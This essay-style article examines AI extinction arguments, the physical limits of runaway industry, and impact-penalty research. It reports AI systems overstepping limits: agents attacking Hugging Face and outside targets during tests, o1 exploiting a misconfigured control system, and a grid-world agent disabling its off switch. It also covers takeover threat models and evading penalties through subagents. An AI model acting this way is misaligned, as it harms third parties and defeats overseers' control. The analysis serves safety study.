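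Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm has a goal only within the set of options its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches through chess positions, and "stop the man from pulling the plug" isn't one, so the program will never consider it, however well it plays. This is correct about chess programs, and it explains why even the best of them have never resisted being shut down.

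The objection is much weaker against systems with general access to a computer, which can run code, send messages and use other people's machines. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents showed that a task set inside a test can lead to actions far outside it, though nobody has shown that those agents maximise anything.

In a reply printed with Yudkowsky's chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen argues that superhuman AI based on explicit reasoning about goals may pose different risks from AI built out of implicit, bottom-up processes. Nobody wrote a list of final goals into today's models, so we can't predict their behaviour from an argument about machines that search for the highest-scoring plan.

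Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI will seek power. Even if resources would help with most goals, a system won't necessarily seize them. Money would help most people achieve their aims, but very few rob banks. An argument that a system will seize resources therefore needs a theory of how the system chooses its actions.

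Omohundro used an example to show how circular preferences waste resources. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel without ending up better off by your own standards. A rival could also offer you a series of trades that each look good to you but together leave you poorer. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only by behaving as if it maximised the expected value of some score. Markets and natural selection remove the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to go further by looking for every weakness it might have and fixing those that didn't require too many resources.

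This is a good argument that advanced AI will become more consistent, but the theorem doesn't determine what the score will measure. A perfectly consistent AI could care above all about staying within its instructions, or want to finish its task using as few resources as possible. Removing circular preferences from either AI would not make it want the resources of the solar system.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to another part of the objection, that no real system can find the best possible plan. They accept this, but argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough system that only approximates one would very likely do the same once it worked out how. They admit that they can't predict from their model when a limited system would begin to behave this way. Their argument also applies only to systems that approximate a maximiser.

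One alternative is an agent that settles for a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this idea, known as satisficing, in 1956. In the calculation above, an AI that was content with a 99 per cent chance of success would need only 47 of the 100 units. But it might still use all 100, because that plan also meets the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that it might even build a second AI that does maximise, since that would be a very reliable way to get a good enough result. Because satisficing permits restraint but does not guarantee it, designers would have to add some reason to prefer the modest plan, such as a penalty for changing the world more than the task requires.

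The objection about maximisers is most convincing against the claim that an AI would use everything, because only a very thorough maximiser would bother to take the last unit of resources. But an AI that left some resources unused would protect people less than the calculation suggests, because the resources they need may not be the last ones taken. An AI built on the Earth would begin with the energy and materials closest to it, so it could make the Earth uninhabitable after using only a tiny fraction of the solar system.

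People have driven many species to extinction, often by clearing their habitats, even though most people wish animals no harm and have many conflicting goals rather than a single one to maximise. This took a large population with growing demands, and some people did try to prevent it. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to resemble the paperclip maker to drive humans to extinction, but it would need a use for resources on a scale that leaves too little for human life.

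## The physical side effects that were feared, with numbers

How soon an AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable depends mostly on how much energy it uses and where the energy comes from. The calculations below use humanity's own energy consumption as a unit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of how growing civilisations heat their planets, puts it at 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

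### Living things as ore

In the example usually credited to Minsky, the machine turns the Earth into computers. Taking the whole planet apart would mean lifting the pieces out of the Earth's gravity, which requires about 2 × 10³² joules. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 40 million years to supply that, while the Sun's entire output would supply it in a week. Only a machine that already collected a large part of the Sun's light could dismantle the planet quickly, and it would probably have made the Earth uninhabitable long before.

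Consuming only the living things on the surface would take far less energy. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen with tiny robots, built mostly of carbon, that copy themselves out of whatever they consume. Living things would be a better source of material for them than rock, which contains about a thousandth as much carbon by weight and hardly any usable energy. If a single robot and its descendants copied themselves every 100 seconds without anything slowing them down, they could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

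Human bodies would supply very little raw material. Eight billion people weigh about 500 million tonnes, a ten-thousandth of the 5 trillion tonnes that Freitas estimates for all living things. By his inventory, the world's coal contains roughly 100,000 times as much carbon as people do. Yudkowsky's point that an AI could use our atoms for something else is correct in principle, but an AI looking for material would have little reason to seek people out. People would be much more likely to die because the AI had used up or ruined what they live on.

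### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in 1969. Yudkowsky has applied it to AI. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* reports his warning that if fusion plants and computing centres kept multiplying, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

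The basic calculation is short. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it. The planet absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 5,900 times what humanity uses. Energy use would therefore have to double between 12 and 13 times to equal the Sun's contribution. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet's temperature becomes

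T = 255 K × (1 + P/A)^(1/4)

where P is the waste heat and A is the absorbed sunlight. If P equals A, the temperature rises by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, from 255 K to 303 K. A rise of one kelvin (K) is the same as a rise of one degree Celsius, so this is a warming of 48 degrees. Greenhouse gases already keep the ground about 33 degrees warmer than the 255 K at which the planet as a whole radiates.

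A rise of 10 K needs much less heat, about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. Energy use would reach that level after just under ten doublings. The table gives the time needed, starting from today's consumption.

| Growth in energy use | Until 1 K of warming | Until 10 K | Until 48 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 460 years | 690 years | 870 years |
| 2 per cent a year | 230 years | 350 years | 440 years |
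| 3 per cent a year | 150 years | 230 years | 290 years |
| 10 per cent a year | 48 years | 72 years | 91 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.5 years | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| Doubling every month | 6.5 months | 10 months | 12.5 months |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* considers growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year, and at those rates waste heat is a problem for the distant future. It becomes urgent only if an AI's industry can grow much faster than any economy has, which depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more robots and factories.

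Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, set a much lower limit for keeping the climate roughly as it is. He allowed 10¹⁵ watts for all the machinery on Earth, about 50 times today's consumption. That would run about 10 kilograms of active nanorobots for each of ten billion people. He also mentioned that some climatologists speculated that 2 × 10¹⁵ watts might melt the polar ice caps. In the formula, this produces only 1 K of warming. Greenhouse gases have already caused more than that and the ice caps remain, although ice sheets can take centuries or longer to melt.

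Extinction would need far more heat than this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why a population spread over the whole planet could not adapt anywhere. A rise of 10 K would ruin farming in many regions and make parts of the tropics deadly, but some people could probably survive in places that are now cold. A rise of 48 K would bring the average surface temperature above 60 °C. But the second case is only two and a half doublings after the first, so survivors of the first would gain little time unless someone stopped the growth.

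### Where the heat calculation fails

The formula assumes an energy source such as fusion, which releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Factories in space would add almost no heat to the Earth unless they beamed their power down.

The formula also leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be larger than the table shows.

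However, the fast rows of the table assume that temperature rises without delay as energy use grows. By Freitas's figures for heat capacity, the 2 × 10¹⁶ watts needed for a 10 K rise would take about a month to warm the air by that much if all the heat stayed in the air, and about a century to warm the oceans by the same amount. An industry that doubled every month could therefore exceed that power well before the ground got 10 K hotter. This would delay the damage but not prevent it, since the industry would keep growing.

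An AI would have reason to limit the heat, because its machines could fail too. But equipment can tolerate temperatures that would kill people, and the easiest ways to cool it might also be lethal. Freitas rejected giant sunshades and planetary heat pumps because they would devastate plant life or the climate. An AI with no use for plants wouldn't share this objection. If it shaded the Earth completely, its machines could release as much heat as the planet now absorbs from the Sun without warming the planet. People would still starve, because crops can't grow without sunlight.

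Freitas also considered removing greenhouse gases, but found that even removing all of them would raise his limit by a factor of 10 to 20 at most, or three or four more doublings. He thought only a move into space would ultimately avoid the limit.

### Blocked sunlight

Space offers far more energy than the Earth does. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A Dyson sphere is a complete shell of collectors, and a Dyson swarm is a cloud of separate ones. Either could leave the Earth in darkness if it lay between the Earth and the Sun.

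Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the Earth's share of the Sun's light as about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI could therefore leave the Earth its usual sunlight and still collect almost all the rest, but it would have to do so on purpose. Whether it would give up even this small share depends on its goals.

The sunlight lost to the collectors could be about 10,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, because the Sun is a wide disk in the sky and each part of it contributes to daylight. A single layer of collectors halfway between the Earth and the Sun would need a gap about 700,000 kilometres across to leave daylight untouched, and the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. It would let through about 5 parts in a million of the Sun's output, which is still a tiny share. Other collectors farther out could reduce the loss by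 catching the light that missed the Earth.

Without a gap, the Earth would be dark but not necessarily cold. The collectors and the machines they powered would give off heat as infrared light, some of which would reach the planet. Plants can't live on infrared, so people would lose their food even if they stayed warm. If none of that heat reached the Earth, losing a tenth of the sunlight would cool the planet by about 7 K, and losing half would cool it by about 40 K.

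For a swarm of collectors around the Sun to capture a tenth of its output, today's energy use would have to double about 41 times, which would take 41 years at one doubling a year. Waste heat would warm the Earth by 10 K after only ten doublings. Collectors placed directly between the Earth and the Sun are much more dangerous for their size. They could block a tenth of the Earth's light after fewer than ten doublings, because all the sunlight they intercepted would otherwise have reached the Earth.

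*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates how a shell of solar cells around the Sun would change the Earth's temperature. It finds that life on Earth could survive only if the shell lay beyond the Earth's orbit, where it would not block sunlight, but heat from the shell would then warm the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts the warming from a large complete sphere at 140 K.

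Peters also described a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 per cent of a sphere of that radius. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity, more than 700 billion times what humanity uses, while warming the Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The mild warming would be irrelevant if the builders took the Earth apart for the silicon, but they could in principle get it from other planets. Humans could therefore survive enormous industry in space if the builders chose the right place and materials.

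### Farmland and air

A solar-powered industry that stayed on the ground would run short of land before it overheated the planet. Drexler also imagined a version of this, in which artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells crowd out real plants and fill the world with "inedible foliage".

If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, covering all the land on Earth would yield about 70 times humanity's present energy use. Energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level. Crops grow on roughly a tenth of the land, so if the panels went there first, they would cover all of it after three doublings. Among the dangers considered here, losing farmland takes the least industrial growth, and it needs no new technology, though an AI might prefer deserts, which have more sun and fewer people.

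Freitas described a faster threat to the land, machines he called "gray lichen" that would build themselves from common elements in rock and run on sunlight. Even if they spread in the best possible pattern, they would need about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of the continents.

The atmosphere is harder to use up. In a September 2026 AFP report, which Prothom Alo published as *Doomsday tech*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said a future AI might remove oxygen from the air, as an example of lethal action beyond our understanding. He gave no calculation, and he did not think current systems posed such a danger.

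Ordinary burning couldn't use up enough oxygen to suffocate people. By Freitas's figures, burning every living thing would use about half a per cent of the oxygen in the air, and burning all the coal another 2 to 5 per cent. For someone at sea level, a loss of 5 per cent would feel like moving a few hundred metres uphill. To suffocate people, an AI would have to bind oxygen to metals on a planetary scale or remove it in some other way. Carbon dioxide from burning the coal would cause harm much sooner, since coal holds 20 to 40 times as much carbon as the air.

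### How much warning there would be

In the slow versions, people would easily notice the danger. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, warming from waste heat would take about 80 years to rise from 1 K to 10 K. If energy use doubled every year, the same rise would take nearly three and a half years. Solar panels on farmland and collectors in orbit would be visible from the start. Whether anyone could stop the expansion would depend on who controlled the power stations and factories by then.

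Freitas thought heat would also reveal self-copying nanorobots. He assumed they would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of robot they built. Robots that consumed the biosphere slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 K would need about 20 months. Faster robots would run hotter, making them easier to detect. He concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection and an effective defence.

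Finney challenged this on the Extropians list in May 2000. He imagined someone scattering billions of seeds around the world before they began to grow, so that no single hot spot stood out. The robots would keep multiplying despite the heat until the temperature approached the boiling point of water. He calculated that this would take only six or seven doublings after the warming became noticeable, or about ten minutes at 100 seconds per doubling.

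Finney's ten minutes is the time the robots need to reach the necessary power. Heating the air to boiling point at that power would take at least two weeks by Freitas's figures, though living things in contact with the robots would heat up within hours. The delay would be little help to anyone without a defence already in place, because the robots would be everywhere by then.

Peter McCluskey pointed out another weakness in relying on heat as a warning. Robots could first kill living things by cutting them into small pieces and leave the reactions that release most of the heat for later, so the biosphere would be dead before much of the heat appeared.

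Of the scenarios in Freitas's paper, "gray dust" would give the least warning. These robots would float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. About 370 million tonnes of them could block the sunlight over the whole Earth. Starting from a single robot, and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would reach that mass in two days. Their shade would first become detectable at 1 per cent of full coverage, only three and a half hours before coverage was complete. Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites, carrying fine nets that could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. This would work only if the defence had been built and deployed beforehand.

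The sudden versions all depend on self-copying machines that nobody has built, and on untested assumptions about their speed and energy use. The slow versions need only more of the power stations, panels and factories that already exist, but they would take years or decades, and the AI would have to keep people from intervening for most of that time.

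## Whether a system can be made to avoid side effects

An obvious safeguard against these scenarios is to instruct the AI to do its task without damaging anything else. Even an AI that didn't care about people would then have a reason to leave the farmland alone. This instruction is hard to program because every action changes the world, and the programmer has to specify which changes count as damage.

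### Counting grams

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a check in which an AI estimates how many grams of matter its plan would affect. He meant the check to ration the AI's computing power, not to limit what it could do. He assumed the AI already regarded harm to people as bad. It would put a plan together using simple rules of thumb, and use a lot of computing power to examine the consequences only if the finished plan might have large, irreversible effects.

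He noticed that a large effect might escape the check if it came from many small actions. A program could wipe part of its own memory through a million tiny decisions, each too small to attract attention. He expected programmers to solve this long before an AI could hurt anyone. As a fallback, he suggested watching for unexpected patterns among the small decisions.

Weight is also a poor guide to danger. An engineered virus weighs almost nothing when it leaves the laboratory, so it passes the check if the AI counts only the matter it handles directly. If the AI counts everything the virus will affect, it has to predict those effects, which takes a lot of computation, and the check was supposed to limit how often the AI makes such predictions. The check also wouldn't stop an AI whose only final goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because examining its plan more closely would give the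 AI no reason to change the plan.

### From a list of harms to a penalty for change

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The simplest remedy is to list forbidden harms, such as by telling a factory robot to assemble widgets without spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. But nobody can list every harm, and any harm left out still has a weight of zero. A capable planner makes these gaps more dangerous, because once the list rules out the easiest harmful plan, the planner moves on to the next easiest, which may involve a harm that nobody thought of.

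Absolute prohibitions can also make an agent useless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task, so a ban on irreversible changes would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

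They and other researchers therefore turned to impact penalties, which lower an agent's score when it changes the world. The general form is

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the current state differs from the baseline, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few seconds, and the programmer doesn't have to mention eggs or vases.

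Whether the penalty works then depends on how d measures change. Arbital's *Low impact* explains that counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because even twitching your thumb has a minute gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. Every action would get the maximum penalty, so the penalty would not favour one action over another.

### Keeping the world's options open

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, measured the options that an action destroys. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a number such as 0.99. (If chance plays a part, they use the expected value under the best strategy.) A state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss over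 all states s:

d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

They tested it in grid worlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back.

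Suppose the room has 100 possible arrangements, of which 95 remain reachable after the sideways push and 20 after the push into the corner. If we ignore the number of steps needed, the penalties are 0.05β and 0.80β, where β is the penalty's weight. Suppose also that the safe route loses the agent two extra points and that each penalty applies once. At a weight of 1, the safe route reduces the penalty by only 0.75 points, so the agent pushes the box into the corner. At a weight of 10, it reduces the penalty by 7.5 points, so the agent takes it. At a weight of 1,000, the penalty for even the sideways push is as large as the goal's value, and the agent does better by leaving the box alone.

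In the published experiment, the agent took the safe route when the penalty used relative reachability, but ignored safety when there was no penalty. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it was to return to the baseline, failed because it gave both pushes the maximum penalty. Neither push can be undone exactly, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

### Limiting changes in the agent's own power

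Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the result of doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

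reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ (sum of Q(s, ∅))

Here λ is the weight, and the division keeps the units of the extra goals from affecting the result. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so the agent receives a large penalty for it even if nobody has mentioned the machine. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests.

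The absolute value signs matter most for the extinction argument because they make the penalty apply to gaining abilities as well as losing them. An agent that disables its own off switch keeps the ability to pursue all its extra goals, which it would have lost by doing nothing, so it receives a large penalty. Seizing the world's computers would be heavily penalised for the same reason. Relative reachability penalises only losses, and it gave the agent no reason to leave the switch alone.

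| Grid-world test | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of the corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Leave the off switch working | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Leave a moving pallet alone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

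The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its surroundings and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the table mostly compares those two design choices.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns that weren't part of its reward. They needed only one extra goal, which a program derived from random exploration.

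| Task | Points, compared with an agent without the penalty | Damage to green patterns, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are real improvements in a fairly chaotic setting, but the results are uneven. In a second set of runs on the first task, the penalised agent did just over half the usual damage, compared with 28 per cent in the first set. The agents were also tested in the surroundings where they had trained, and they could still do serious damage while learning.

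Later research has mostly moved to language models, which have no neat list of possible states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how researchers now tend to look for side effects when they test an agent, for example by having another model imitate the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty for language-model agents by having weaker AI overseers score each proposed action and adjusting the penalty's weight during use.

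### Where the penalties fail

An agent can behave badly if its penalty compares the world with the wrong baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible.

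Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted avoids this but creates a different problem. The agent earned its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to be smashed, because it would have been smashed if the agent had done nothing. *Worrying about the Vase* describes a version in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved to keep its overall impact low.

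Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work afterwards. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If a car's driving system does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and the passenger's coffee spills, so the system isn't penalized if it spills the coffee while driving. Competing AIs could produce a much worse case. If a rival would have covered the farmland with solar panels anyway, an AI that covers it first changes very little compared with doing nothing.

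A penalty on change also discourages improvements. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage using it. Designers can make the penalty distinguish good changes from bad ones, but then they have to specify human values, which they hoped to avoid.

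Better prediction can make a penalty on side effects harder to set. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that a very capable AI might foresee large differences next month from almost anything it does today. A heavily weighted penalty would stop it from doing anything, while one light enough to let it work might no longer deter it from causing a hurricane. Describing the world in less detail would help, but an AI that can redesign itself might restore the detail in order to predict well.

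An agent might also avoid a penalty on side effects by having another machine do its task. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that is penalized whenever its own ability to reach a red button changes. The robot could build a second robot to do the task without that restriction, while keeping its own ability to reach the button the same. Omohundro similarly expected his chess robot to get around a ban on changing itself by building another machine.

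This loophole weakens attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability. Attainable utility preservation limits the agent's own power, which does little good if the agent can create a powerful partner. Relative reachability penalises the loss of reachable states, so it still covers irreversible damage done by the partner. Designers could count the abilities of every machine the agent builds or influences, but they would first need a way to identify those machines among all the other software in the world.

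### Setting the weight in advance

An AI with a limited task may gain almost nothing by taking the last resources that people need. In the earlier calculation with 100 units, a penalty slightly above 0.00008 would have stopped the AI from taking them. The best argument for impact penalties is that they needn't measure human values accurately if the AI has so little to gain from causing harm.

An open-ended goal is much harder to restrain. Suppose an AI scores one point per paperclip and loses 1,000 points for each unit of change to the world. If it can make only 10 paperclips per unit of change, acting loses points, so it does nothing. If it invents a method that makes 10,000 paperclips per unit of change, it gains a net 9,000 points per unit, and its best plan is to change the world as much as it can. A penalty that stops a weak AI can therefore fail to restrain a more capable one. A cap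 on the reward, or a penalty that grows faster than the reward, could prevent this particular failure.

Designers can't simply find the right weight by experiment. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be very narrow, so a single reduction could turn an agent that does nothing into one that does serious damage. The grid-world results depended on this kind of tuning. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe behaviour that was hidden from the agent. Tuning by experiment is reasonable in a grid world because a failure only breaks a simulated vase.

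Overman and Bayati's method raises the weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight. Over a long run, this keeps the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. The method suits failures that people can survive and count, but it can't correct for a first failure that leaves nobody in control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented even good penalties as an addition to extensive testing and careful design, not a replacement.

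### What agents did in 2026

Current AI agents let us check whether systems given a task cause harm that nobody asked for. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Their interest in Hugging Face came from the assignment, and METR's account doesn't require any hostility towards the company. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a harmful software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

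The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both OpenAI models attacked through software the targets relied on, and nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for Astra, so its figure doesn't show how often the released product would do this.

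The increase is evidence against the hope that greater intelligence alone will make harmful blunders rarer. But a model needs skill to complete such an attack, and Sol may have tried and failed more often than Astra, so the two percentages don't show whether Astra was more willing to stray from its assignment or only better at succeeding once it did.

The agents chose the break-ins as a means to something else, so the break-ins weren't side effects by the strict definition. The disruption to the victims is closer to a side effect, since the agents' plans would have worked just as well without it. The cases support the general claim that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, without malice and for very little gain.

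These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which breaking into computers was part of the work, so their behavior is a poor guide to how agents act when they book flights or write reports. No agent tried to take over land, power stations or raw materials. A system that is willing to break into a company's computers also wouldn't necessarily kill people for a similar gain, because a model can give some harms far more weight than others.

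Tests in which a system must give something up to avoid harm could reveal more about those weights. *HarvestBench* (2026) gives a language-model agent a task that never mentions animals, then measures whether it will use extra fuel to avoid killing them. This distinguishes a model's stated values from what it will give up to act on them. A superintelligence might have to give up far more than some fuel to spare people, and a model that makes a small sacrifice in a test might not make a large one.

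## Whether a superintelligence would leave people alive

A superintelligence might spare people even if its goals included no penalty for side effects, because it would gain so little by killing them. Members of the Extropians mailing list argued about this in March 1999, and their e-mails contain early forms of several later arguments.

### Atoms and octillionths

On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky described a case in which the Powers might keep people they had no other use for. If other species could discover or deduce that a Singularity kills the species that starts it, some might refuse to start one. A Power that wanted those Singularities to happen would then have a reason to let its own creators live. Yudkowsky thought that even if only one species in a septillion (10²⁴) worked this out, it would be logical to devote an octillionth (10⁻²⁷) of all available resources to running humans.

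An octillionth of the Sun's output is about 0.4 watts, and a human body uses about 100 watts. That fraction would keep a whole population alive only if the Powers controlled a great many galaxies. At the end of the e-mail, Yudkowsky wrote that predicting how the Powers would treat humanity was a "fifty-fifty coinflip".

Billy Brown, another member of the list, replied the next day that he had heard many frightening stories about the Singularity but none that came close to making sense. If an AI could quickly become a Power by itself, he expected it to move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He couldn't see it being concerned about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". If self-improvement turned out to be harder, he said, many minds would advance together and there would never be a single Power.

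Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, answered, "Why not?" He wrote that if a Power was even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

Brown replied that such a mind would be too impatient. He imagined one that runs a trillion times faster than a human mind, so that a day spent moving matter would feel like 2.7 billion years. It would build a computer from a few cubic metres of material and then leave. It might move into an artificial reality, if physics allows that, or to a place with extreme conditions, such as the surface of a neutron star. He conceded a very small chance that moving into an artificial reality would destroy the Earth as a side effect.

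In *Migrating SI*, Clemmensen (1999) objected that a mind in such a hurry wouldn't want to spend time travelling. If it needed a neutron star, it would make one out of the Sun. If it had to leave, it would take as much of the solar system's mass as it could use. Brown answered that the Sun is too light to become a neutron star, which is true of stars that evolve naturally. He also listed the assumptions Clemmensen's argument needed, including that the mind had no morals and no faster way to travel, and thought them all questionable. In July Yudkowsky (1999) speculated that superintelligences might leave the universe, but that this would take something as violent as a supernova.

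Brown's argument depends on unknown physics, and impatience could also make things worse for people. If a mind loses so much from a day's delay, it loses just as much when the delay is needed to protect the Earth. It could also leave copies of itself behind to use the solar system.

### Why a low cost is not enough

People who want AI development to go as fast as possible often argue that a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers that an AI that enclosed the Sun would lose the same fraction of its sunlight by sparing Earth's share as the French billionaire Bernard Arnault would lose of his $170 billion by giving away $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. If he spent $77 on something, it would be because he wanted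 it, not because he was rich. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things to spend it on.

As in the earlier calculation with 100 units of resources, the AI spares people only if v, the value it places on their survival, is greater than the value to it of the resources it would give up by sparing them. If v is zero, it would not spare them even if that took a millionth of those resources.

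Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for people to survive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly seven millionths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

He also considers the hope that a superintelligence might be easygoing and stop after collecting a few gigawatts of power. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that persists with hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was asked to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a task, but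 weak evidence that a system will keep seeking more resources after finishing one.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two reasons why a truly indifferent AI would kill people. The first is that living things contain energy it could use. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even at that figure, the whole biosphere would hold less energy than the Sun gives off in a millisecond. The second reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

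In another comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from building industry quickly without having to keep the Earth habitable, which he thought would save the AI closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on many minor aims. His examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

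Ryan Greenblatt gives similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take less, and keeping only uploads (scanned brains running on computers) might take a trillionth.

These figures assume a patient AI. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is over four million times Greenblatt's figure of a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, because much of what it stood to gain would lose its value before the AI could obtain it.

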